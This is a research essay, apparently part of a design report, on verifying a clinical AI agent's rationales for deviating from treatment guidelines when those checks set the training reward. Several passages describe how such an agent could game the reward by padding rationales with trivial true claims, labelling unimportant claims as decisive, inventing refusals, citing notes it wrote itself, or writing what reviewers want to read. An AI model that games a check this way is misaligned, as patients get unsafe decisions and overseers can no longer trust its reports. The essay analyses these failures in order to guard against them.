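These statements matter most for a deviation rationale, since the check is meant to catch false claims. B's date should be an easy case, but clinicians would probably disagree more about whether a patient's source of bleeding counts as "treated".

VeriFact's judge may also handle dates poorly. It did no better when it was given the retrieved statements in date order with timestamps than in order of relevance without them, and Chung and colleagues suggest that it was insensitive to time. The timestamps also date the notes, not the events they describe. A note from last month that mentions B's old bleed would carry last month's date, and the judge could mistake that for the date of the bleed.

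VeriFact also did worse on the clinicians' own summaries, which included information from conversations and from notes missing from the database. It often labeled claims "not supported" where clinicians labeled them "not addressed". Merging those two labels raised agreement on these summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%. A rationale for deviating from a guideline could cause the same problem if it relies on something the patient has just said. No one trained a model against VeriFact, so its accuracy on text written to pass its checks is unknown.

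### Citations that ordinary code can check

Another design requires the policy model to cite an entry in the record for each claim, including the entry's value and date. Ordinary code then compares the citation with the record.

For B's bleed, the code would check that the cited entry exists in B's record, describes a major bleed, matches the cited date, and falls within the 90-day limit. However persuasive the wording, the claim fails the 90-day test if the agent cites the true date and fails the date match if it cites a false one. The code must use the date of the bleed rather than the date of the note, or the agent could cite last month's note about the old bleed.

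Checking claims against the record works best for structured entries, such as laboratory results and prescriptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) uses records in FHIR, a standard format for health data, and notes that a program can verify answers against the record. Even structured data has irregularities. In the paper's example, one of a patient's three prescriptions contains the drug's details, while the other two point to a separate entry. Code that looked only for separate entries would miss a drug the patient was taking.

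A language model can also translate a claim into a database query. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) did this for claims such as "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours". The query can draw on a medical knowledge base as well as the record. For example, to check whether a patient had received a vasodilator, one query linked the recorded drug, nitroprusside, to an entry that listed it as a vasodilator. The model could still write the wrong query, but the database would return the same answer each time that query was run.

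*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks statements against the patient's record using rules for numbers, times, negation and logical implication, without a language model. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82, so rules alone still make a fair number of mistakes.

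### A genuine quote may not support the claim

Much of a patient's record is free text, which is usually cited by quoting it. Code can confirm that a quote is genuine but not that it supports the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked 14 models 222 questions based on four American guidelines and told them to follow every claim with a word-for-word quote. Code checked that the quotes were genuine, allowing for small formatting differences, and a judge model decided whether they supported the claims. The table shows results for four of the models.

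| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quote fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the unsupported claims added a detail that the quote lacked. For example, claude-opus-5 advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quote gave only the dose and the purpose. Similarly, the quote "major bleed" would not support the claim "recent major bleed" because it doesn't include when the bleed happened.

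When a model's quotes did not support a detail in its claim, the model had usually quoted too little rather than invented the detail. Quotes from claude-opus-5 fully supported 37.1% of its claims, but the share rose to 85.1% when a judge also searched the passages the model had read. Telling models to quote support for every point of a claim helped most of them but did not close the gap. A policy model therefore needs practice in citing before its citations affect the reward, or training will penalize true claims whose quotes are too short.

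Patient notes may be harder to cite than guidelines. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a shared task that could test this. It has 167 cases with numbered sentences from clinical notes, and one part requires systems to name the smallest set of sentences needed to answer a patient's question.

Checking claims against the record requires both code and a model. Code gives the same result every time and is unaffected by persuasive wording, but it can check only facts in a form that its programmers anticipated. A model can process free text and recognise paraphrases, but wording can lead it to the wrong result. It is sensible to use code to check dates, values and drug names, and a model only for what remains.

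### Copying the record instead of describing it

The agent could also copy facts from the record instead of describing them. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeLLM* for questions about British clinical guidelines. They numbered the lines of each guideline and had a model return only the numbers of the relevant lines. A program then copied out those lines, so the answer could not contain invented wording.

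This worked better than asking the model to copy the text itself, and the answers included up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. Prompts that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences gave more precise answers but systematically left out relevant material.

For B, the agent would select the entry for the bleed and the program would print it with its date, so the agent could not call the bleed recent. It also could not copy a refusal that nobody had recorded. It could still leave out relevant entries, such as the stable haemoglobin, and it would have to write the warrant itself. The designer could therefore restrict the factual part of the rationale to copied entries and allow free text only for the argument. Ive and colleagues did not test their method on patient records or use it in training.

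### Training with claim checks as the reward

Other researchers have used claim checks to train clinical models, though not for guideline deviations. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o split each note into claims and compared them with the conversation.

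The reward combined two measures. Precision (P) is the share of claims in the note that the conversation supports, and recall (R) is the share of claims in the conversation that the note includes:

reward = 10 × 2PR / (P + R)

After training, precision on new conversations rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69, but the same kind of check provided both the reward and these scores. GPT-5 also compared the trained model's notes with the original model's on a separate set of conversations. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity but rated the two about equally for factuality, although it counted fewer invented statements in the trained model's notes. The evidence of greater accuracy is therefore mixed.

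A recall term would also help with deviations, because precision alone doesn't measure what a rationale leaves out. If clinicians listed the facts that a rationale for patient A must mention, the agent would lose reward for omitting the specialist's advice to restart treatment.

Shin and Kim (2026) came closer to rewarding citations in *GLoC-EHR*. They trained a small model to predict whether hospital patients would die, stay longer than a week or return within 30 days. The model had to list its evidence before answering. A program compared each item with the coded events in the patient's record. An item matched only if it shared enough words with an event and agreed with it on details such as negation and whether the finding concerned the patient or a relative.

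The share of listed items with no match in the record fell from 58% to 44% during this stage of training. It stayed at 58% when the researchers removed the evidence-related parts of the training. The reward therefore seems to have helped, but nearly half of the evidence still had no match, possibly in part because a word-based program misses paraphrases. For deviations, the program would also need to compare dates.

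Shin and Kim scored only the list of evidence, not the explanation that followed it. An agent trained this way could list B's bleed correctly and then call it recent in the next paragraph, so the check has to cover every factual statement in the rationale.

Accurate evidence did not improve the model's predictions, which were about as good without the evidence-related training. The researchers also hid the record entries the model had cited and had it write a new response. It cited those findings slightly less often, but its answers changed no more than when they hid entries it had not cited. A true citation is therefore weak evidence that the model based its decision on the cited fact.

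### Why an average invites padding

The simplest reward based on these labels is the share of claims that the record supports. B's rationale has three supported claims out of five, so it scores 0.6. If the agent adds seven true but trivial claims, such as B's latest blood pressure and the date of a flu vaccination, the reward rises to 10/12, or 0.83, even though the false date is still there and the decision is no better.

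Experiments outside medicine show that models exploit this kind of reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, partly because it had added facts that were less relevant. Rewarding relevance as well raised that share to 54.4%, and precision still improved by 23.1 points.

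Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this work with about a tenth of the training. They did not get the large gain in precision, but they confirmed the weakness in the reward, which rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. About 36% of the model's biographies contained such claims. Models trained by other methods produced them about as often, so this reward did not cause them, though it did not discourage them either.

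Shin and Kim's reward discourages padding by giving less credit for common findings. Mentioning a finding earns 1 − f, where f is the share of training records that contain it. Repeated and unsupported items earn nothing. The program divides the total by the number of items, or by four if there are fewer than four.

Suppose 20% of records contain atrial fibrillation and 5% a major bleed. Those two claims would score 0.80 and 0.95. B's age would score zero because the method gives no credit for such details. The two unsupported claims would also score zero, so the overall score would be 1.75/5, or 0.35. Adding seven supported claims that each appear in 90% of records would lower it to 2.45/12, or 0.20. However, B's childhood operation might get almost full credit because it is rare, even though it is irrelevant to anticoagulants. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses relevance directly by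 requiring each part of a response to be necessary as well as correct.

### All-or-nothing rules

A stricter approach gives no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a judge found no contradiction with retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a reward based on the share of supported claims.

Both rewards reduced the share of false claims in long answers, from 61.9% to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing rule and to 40.6% with the average. They differed more in their effect on general quality. On a benchmark of everyday requests, the model scored 54.7 before training, 53.9 after training with the all-or-nothing rule, and 42.2 after training with the average. The model trained on the average had learned to add irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements.

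A model can also get around the all-or-nothing rule by saying very little, because such an answer is unlikely to contradict anything. When Chen and colleagues let the model drift too far from its original behaviour, it began to write very short, uninformative answers.

For deviations, it makes most sense to apply the strict rule only to decisive claims, those the argument needs. B's rationale depends on two claims, that there was a major bleed and that it was recent. The ibuprofen adds to the argument but would not normally justify withholding treatment on its own. The next table compares four rules. Its third rationale replaces "recent" with "six years ago", and the fourth gives B's age and diagnosis and adds an invented refusal by telephone.

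| Rule | "Recent" | "Recent", plus seven trivial claims | "Six years ago" | Invented refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1 if no claim is contradicted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if every claim is supported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if every decisive claim is supported | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the averaging rule, the padded false rationale scores higher than the honest one. The second rule lets the agent invent anything that the record does not mention. The third rejects the honest rationale because of its ibuprofen claim, which may be true. Only the last rule separates the honest rationale from the other three rationales. The honest rationale still fails on its warrant, which the verifier judges separately.

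The last rule gives a decisive claim no credit whether the record contradicts it or does not address it. This also avoids having to tell the two cases apart, which VeriFact found difficult. The rule is fair in training on past cases, where the agent knows only what is in the record and must have invented or guessed anything else. In a working clinic, the patient may really have refused by telephone that morning, so the system should ask a clinician to confirm the refusal and record it.

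### Who marks a claim as decisive

The policy model should not choose which of its claims are decisive. If it did, it could mark B's age and diagnosis as decisive, treat the date as background and receive the full reward. The model would learn this shortcut quickly, because every attempt that used it would score 1.

Before training starts, clinicians should write a short checklist of the facts that each type of reason depends on. For a recent major bleed, the list might require that the bleed meets the definition of "major" and that it happened within the last 90 days. Patient A's record satisfies both. A fact belongs on the list if the argument would no longer justify the deviation if that fact were false.

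The rule should apply to every item on the checklist, including those the rationale leaves out. Otherwise the agent could write "The patient has had a major bleed", omit the date, and pass because its only decisive claim is true.

A separate model can match the claims in a rationale to the checklist, and clinicians can review a sample of its matches. If no checklist covers the agent's reason, the case should go to a clinician and not count toward the reward. Clinicians can then write a checklist for that reason if it is common and sound.

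### How errors reach the reward

Each step can go wrong, and the effect on training depends on which way the error goes.

| Step | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "Recent major bleed" becomes "major bleed" | A false rationale earns the reward |
| Retrieval | The search misses the entry for a true claim | A true rationale earns nothing |
| Retrieval | The search finds "source of bleeding untreated" but misses a later note that doctors treated it | An outdated rationale earns the reward |
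| Labelling | The judge takes the date of a note for the date of the bleed | A false rationale earns the reward |

Splitting a response into claims can give inconsistent or wrong results. Amatya and colleagues ran the same checker twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. VeriFact's splitter once turned a sentence listing several tests and several findings into the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that scan could not show. A checklist makes splitting errors less harmful, because the rationale fails if a date is missing.

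Retrieving more of the record helps avoid missed entries. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians improved as the number of retrieved statements rose from 5 to 50, and had not levelled off at 50. Agreement was also higher when VeriFact searched the patient's whole record instead of only the current hospital stay. For patient B, a search limited to recent notes would probably miss the original report of the bleed.

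When a rationale passes only if every checked claim is supported, each added claim makes a true rationale more likely to be rejected. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. A true rationale would pass 86% of the time if the checker tested only its three decisive claims (0.95³), but 54% of the time if it tested all 12 claims (0.95¹²). Given the 70% break-even point from the earlier reward example, the agent would learn to deviate when three claims are checked and never to deviate when all 12 are, so checklists should be short.

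Amatya and colleagues found that their checker, which searched the web for evidence, was less reliable when it rejected claims than when it accepted them. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that the checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support for it. A clinical checker with the same weakness would mostly penalize honest rationales, and the agent would become too cautious.

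False claims may be wrongly accepted less often, but training can make these errors more common. If the checker regularly confuses the date of a note with the date of an event, the agent will learn to cite recent notes about old events. To find such errors before training, the designer can change one decisive fact in each of a set of true rationales and count how many the checker still accepts. Separate counts for dates, values, drugs and refusals show where the checker needs work.

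### What the checking costs

Checking claims by hand would be far too slow for training. VeriFact's clinicians spent an average of about 2.4 minutes on each label. If an agent makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 cases and each rationale has five claims, one pass through the cases produces 40,000 claims. At that rate, a clinician would need about 1,600 hours to check them.

Models are faster, but checking each claim still takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues' method, which compares the whole answer with the documents in one step, processed two to four times as many answers as a method that checked each claim. The one-step method has a drawback for deviations, because its single verdict does not show which claim failed and so cannot be combined with a checklist.

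A designer could keep the separate labels with less computation. Jhaveri and colleagues extracted the claims from each conversation once and reused them throughout training. A designer could also extract the claims from each patient's record once, since the record doesn't change between attempts at a case. The checker also needs to examine only the decisive claims, and code can settle many of those with almost no computation. For B, the checker would need to look up one hospital report and compare its date with the 90-day limit.

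## What a record check cannot settle

A rationale can pass every check on its claims and still defend a bad decision. The agent may leave out facts that count against the decision, or cite true facts that do not justify it. The record may also be wrong. A sound reason can fail the check because nobody wrote it down. Each problem has a partial remedy, but the remedies take work and some reject good reasons.

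### True facts, selectively chosen

In one version of patient A's case, doctors have treated the source of the bleeding and a specialist advises restarting the anticoagulant. The rationale "recent major bleed" is still true, and the bleed falls within the 90-day limit. A check that starts from the agent's claims can miss the specialist's letter, because no claim mentions it.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that omissions are harder to detect than false statements because a system has to go through the chart, decide which facts matter and check whether the text covers them. Omissions may also be more common. The paper cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements.

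The remedy is a separate search for contrary facts. Unlike a critic, the system that runs it should get no reward that depends on the verdict, so that it has no incentive to exaggerate. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) uses a two-sided search of this kind to predict outcomes from long patient records. A language model runs one search for evidence that the patient will have the outcome and another for evidence that the patient will not. If either search finds too little, the model writes a narrower query and tries again. It then makes a case for each answer and compares the strength, directness and clinical relevance of the evidence. For patient A, a search for reasons to give the anticoagulant would have a good chance of finding the specialist's letter.

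When Cao and colleagues removed the two-sided step, accuracy in predicting the severity of anaemia fell from 57.0% to 46.8%, and accuracy in predicting long hospital stays fell from 74.1% to 70.6%. They removed the opposing search and the comparison together, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. Their system also favours text entries near the beginning or end of a patient's history. A decisive entry from the middle, such as the report of B's bleed six years ago, could therefore rank too low to be useful.

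The designer can list the sources the search must cover for each type of reason. For a recent bleed, these might include hospital reports, procedure notes and specialists' letters. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) measures the share of required sources that an agent consulted for the right patient and period, and separately scores whether the agent's citations support its claims.

The computing cost is modest. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on past hospital records to predict which sentences clinicians would include in a summary. A language model then checks the 100 highest-ranked sentences against a new summary and flags any that the summary does not cover. Checking a summary takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13. At that rate, screening eight rationales for each of 1,000 cases would cost $240 to $1,040. Searching each record once for each possible action would cost less, because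 the facts against withholding a drug do not depend on how the agent words its rationale.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the flagged omissions. At least one clinician considered the omission clinically meaningful in 56.4% of cases, but both did in only 28.4%. If every flagged omission lowered the reward, the agent would learn to mention everything. A safer reward would penalize omitting only those facts that clinicians have listed in advance as undermining a particular reason, such as "source treated" when the reason is a recent bleed.

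Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions their method missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. A designer can get a partial answer with less work by adding a contrary fact to the records of some justified cases and counting how often the search finds it.

### When the facts do not justify the action

"This patient has had a major bleed" is true of patient B, but it is not a good enough reason to withhold the anticoagulant. If a language model judges that step, persuasive wording may influence it. The designer can reduce this risk by writing the guideline's exceptions as explicit conditions for a program to test. An invented rule for delaying anticoagulation might require all of the following:

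- The patient had a major bleed in the last 90 days.
- Doctors have not yet treated its source.
- No specialist has advised restarting.

Patient B fails the 90-day condition. The version of patient A with the specialist's letter fails the other two. The original patient A passes only if the program treats a missing treatment entry as proof that doctors have not treated the source. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes guideline rules that avoid this assumption by distinguishing conditions that the record proves or contradicts from those on which the evidence conflicts or is missing.

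*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a language model extracts facts from the record and fixed rules apply the guideline to them. On one benchmark, the system's conclusions agreed with the reference 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best method in which the same small model applied the guideline itself. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the system's advantage was less than half a percentage point.

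Fixed rules still give wrong results if the extracted facts are wrong. For lung cancer records, the rules calculated the disease stage from details the model had extracted. Even in the best comparison, the stage was exactly right in only 31.9% of cases, although no competing method did better. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might extract the details more accurately. The rules also took work to write. Two large language models helped draft them, and the researchers then ran audits and tests and reviewed the code by hand.

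A Dutch project on atrial fibrillation shows which guideline conditions are hard to turn into code. *Improving stroke prevention in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that compared each patient's treatment with the national guideline for general practitioners. Bleeding at the back of the eye had no diagnostic code, so the program could not check for it. The guideline mentioned severe kidney and liver failure without giving cut-off values, so the researchers had to choose their own. Recorded stroke diagnoses were often incomplete or inaccurate, so the program prompted the doctor to enter the type of stroke. The type matters because a stroke caused by a clot is a reason to give anticoagulants, whereas one caused by bleeding may be a reason not to.

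An explicit condition can also be too broad. The trial that followed, reported in *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2017), counted previous large bleeds as a contraindication to warfarin and related drugs. The paper's description gives no time limit. Read literally, the rule would have excused withholding warfarin from patient B. A clinician can notice the missing limit in a written rule and add one, but this is much harder when the gap is hidden in a model's judgement.

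In *A CDE-based data structure for radiotherapeutic decision-making in breast cancer*, Dennstädt, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) built a structured format from one Swiss hospital's procedures and applied it to six American guidelines. The format could represent 151 of the 216 criteria they found in them (70%). A format designed for those guidelines would presumably cover more.

Rules also have to be updated as guidelines change. In 2013, Arts and colleagues counted about 100 Dutch guidelines for general practitioners, a tenth of which changed every year. Explicit conditions, like MedGuideX's programs, cover only the exceptions that someone has written into them, so clinicians would have to judge any other reason for deviating.

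### Records that are wrong

Much of the text in patient records is copied. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a note by another author.

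Suppose a doctor wrote six years ago that patient B had recently had a major bleed, and colleagues have copied the sentence into new notes ever since. The agent can now cite a note from last month that supports its false claim word for word, or even ten notes that all repeat the same observation. To prevent this, the check should trace copied text to the earliest note that contains it and use that note's date. A search for matching runs of ten words would find exact copies but miss paraphrases.

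Lists of a patient's current diagnoses, known as problem lists, are also unreliable. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 studies and found that these lists were often incomplete or out of date, partly because it was unclear who should maintain them. It cites evidence that the lists omit 30 to 50% of relevant chronic conditions. A check should therefore not treat a diagnosis as false just because the list omits it, or assume that every listed diagnosis is current.

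Software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes introduces other errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 pilot in which physicians in California checked 356 drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. In one draft, the software wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, which would add a point to the patient's stroke risk score. In another, it confused a medicine stopped years earlier with one stopped the day before, an error much like calling B's bleed recent.

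Doctors can correct such drafts before signing them, but they left 14.9% unchanged among the 960 drafts with editing data. Some of these may not have needed changes. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 consultations, clinicians mostly edited clinical facts such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and changed the style much less often.

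Errors can also enter before the software writes anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that, in simulated consultations, two products carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. Of the ten errors in interpreting what patients said, one product repeated eight and the other all ten. A recorded refusal may therefore differ from what the patient said.

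For decisive facts, the check can look for a second kind of evidence. A major bleed, for example, should usually leave a hospital report or a fall in haemoglobin as well as a sentence in a note. But requiring more evidence will also make the check reject more true reasons.

### Evidence from before the decision and from another source

Suppose the agent drafts a clinic note for patient B on Monday that describes the old bleed as recent. On Tuesday it recommends withholding the anticoagulant and cites Monday's note. The quote is genuine and supports the claim, but it comes from a note the agent wrote.

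The check must therefore require that evidence for a decisive claim predate the decision and come from a source other than the agent. Cao and colleagues set a similar date limit, using only events up to the time of the prediction. For deviations, a program should date evidence by when the entry was saved. Otherwise the agent could write a note after its decision and backdate the event. This test is separate from the 90-day limit, which depends on the date of the bleed.

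A false statement written by the agent can pass a check of author and date. A doctor may sign the agent's draft without changing it, or a colleague may copy the false statement into a new note. If the agent later cites that note to support a new decision, the note predates the decision and has a human author. The record system should mark text that the agent wrote and keep the mark when someone signs or copies it. The text can count as independent evidence once a clinician has checked it against the original report or with the patient.

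Training on archived records may not reveal this problem, because they contain none of the agent's own notes for it to cite. If the designer lets the agent write in a simulated record, it could learn to write statements that help its later rationales pass, such as a note that calls a bleed recent. Before deployment, the designer should add false notes by the agent to some test records, including signed and copied versions, and confirm that the check rejects them.

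The rule also excludes some genuine evidence. If B tells the agent they do not want an anticoagulant, the agent's note may be the only record of the refusal. A nurse may also observe something at nine but record it at noon, after the agent has made its decision. A recording or a message in the patient's own words could serve as a separate source. Without one, a clinician would have to confirm the fact.

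### Reasons nobody recorded

Clinicians have long complained about evaluators who look only at the record. For *A pilot qualitative study to explore stakeholder opinions regarding prescribing quality indicators* (2012), Martirosyan, Markhorst and colleagues interviewed 16 people from Dutch organisations about measures of diabetes treatment. The problem they raised most often was that evaluators ignore the reasons for not prescribing a recommended drug. One diabetologist said that outsiders see a score of 80% for prescribing metformin as "very bad", even though there can be good reasons not to prescribe it.

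Insurers and health inspectors agreed that such reasons exist but said they usually could not see them. Clinicians and patient representatives added that records lacked patients' treatment preferences and the social and economic circumstances that might influence them.

A doctor may also notice at the bedside that a patient is unsteady or confused about their tablets, and act on it without writing it down. AI drafting doesn't necessarily solve this. In the California pilot, one draft left out a discussion of home safety and assisted living, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

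A strict check would reject deviations based on reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose an agent in a working clinic proposes 100 deviations, of which 70 are justified. The record supports the decisive claims in 50 of those 70, while the other 20 depend on something a patient said or a clinician saw but nobody recorded.

Of the 30 unjustified deviations, the record contradicts the decisive claim in 10 and contains nothing about it in 15. In the last 5, the claim appears to have support because the record contains an old error or the search missed a contrary fact. A lenient rule rejects a deviation only if the record contradicts the claim, while a strict rule accepts a deviation only if the record supports the claim.

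| | Lenient rule | Strict rule | Strict rule, with clinicians judging unrecorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified deviations accepted, out of 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Unjustified deviations accepted, out of 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| False-positive rate | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Cases for clinicians to review | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The last column assumes that the clinicians are always right. Without them, the lenient rule makes 20 mistakes and the strict rule makes 25, so a designer who only counted errors before training would choose the lenient rule.

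But the lenient rule also accepts invented reasons, like the telephone refusal in the earlier example. If the agent learned to invent a reason for each of the 30 unjustified deviations, the rule would accept them all.

The strict rule has a different effect on training. It accepts all the justified deviations with recorded reasons and none of the others. With the same benefit of 0.3 and penalty of 1 as in the earlier reward example, the agent gains 0.3 from each justified deviation that the record supports and loses 0.7 from each one that the record does not. The agent would therefore learn to avoid deviating for unrecorded reasons, even though the rule accepts 71% of justified deviations overall, just above the 70% break-even point. It would learn to respect a recorded allergy but recommend the drug to a patient who has just refused it.

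An agent trained only on archived records could make the same mistake, because it has never earned a reward for acting on an unrecorded reason. The designer could add training cases in which a simulated patient refuses treatment, and count the transcript as evidence from another source. Real patients may be less clear than simulated ones, so human review would still be necessary.

### Appeals to a human reviewer

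One reviewer would need about three hours to check the 35 cases in the example at five minutes each. In practice it would take longer, because a chart cannot show whether an unrecorded conversation took place. The reviewer would have to ask the patient or a clinician who was there.

Arts and colleagues planned something similar, with an independent committee to judge doctors' reasons for rejecting the program's advice and contact the doctors when necessary. But in the trial, doctors opened only 5% of the 3,848 notifications, and the group that had to give reasons declined just five recommendations. Four of the reasons were unrelated to the guideline or concerned the program's failure to detect warfarin, which left one usable reason.

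A clinic would therefore need to make someone responsible for answering requests and decide what happens in the meantime. For a patient like B, both starting and withholding an anticoagulant carry risks, so the system should show the decision as unresolved instead of choosing automatically.

Israel has run a national appeals process since 2021. Hospitals can ask the Ministry of Health to leave individual patients out of a quality score if the hospital missed the target for reasons beyond its control, such as a patient's refusal. Each quarter, the hospital's quality manager writes a justification for each case, sometimes after consulting a supervising nurse, and the ministry decides.

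Awawdi, Maoz and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten of these managers for *From exception to insight*. Only one knew the published guidelines well, and three believed there were none. Only two could describe how the ministry reached its decisions. Managers wanted personal feedback when an appeal failed, and rejections left them frustrated. Four felt that the ministry saw appeals as attempts to manipulate the system and discouraged them. Others said the process made them feel heard.

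Experienced managers also said the ministry accepted more of their appeals as they learned the process. They may have become better at recognising valid cases, or at writing what the ministry wanted to read. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the study did not check whether the ministry's decisions were right. An agent could also learn to write what its human reviewers want to read, which is another reason to keep these cases out of the reward.

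For a clinical agent, reviewers should work from published criteria and tell the treating clinician why they rejected a reason. When they confirm a fact, they should enter it in the record with the date, their name and how they confirmed it. If B's refusal is in the record, the next check can find it without another appeal, but someone should still ask B from time to time whether they have changed their mind.

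Awawdi and colleagues warn that appeals may not work on a large scale because of the paperwork. A clinic with too few reviewers could start with the patients whom a wrong decision would harm most.
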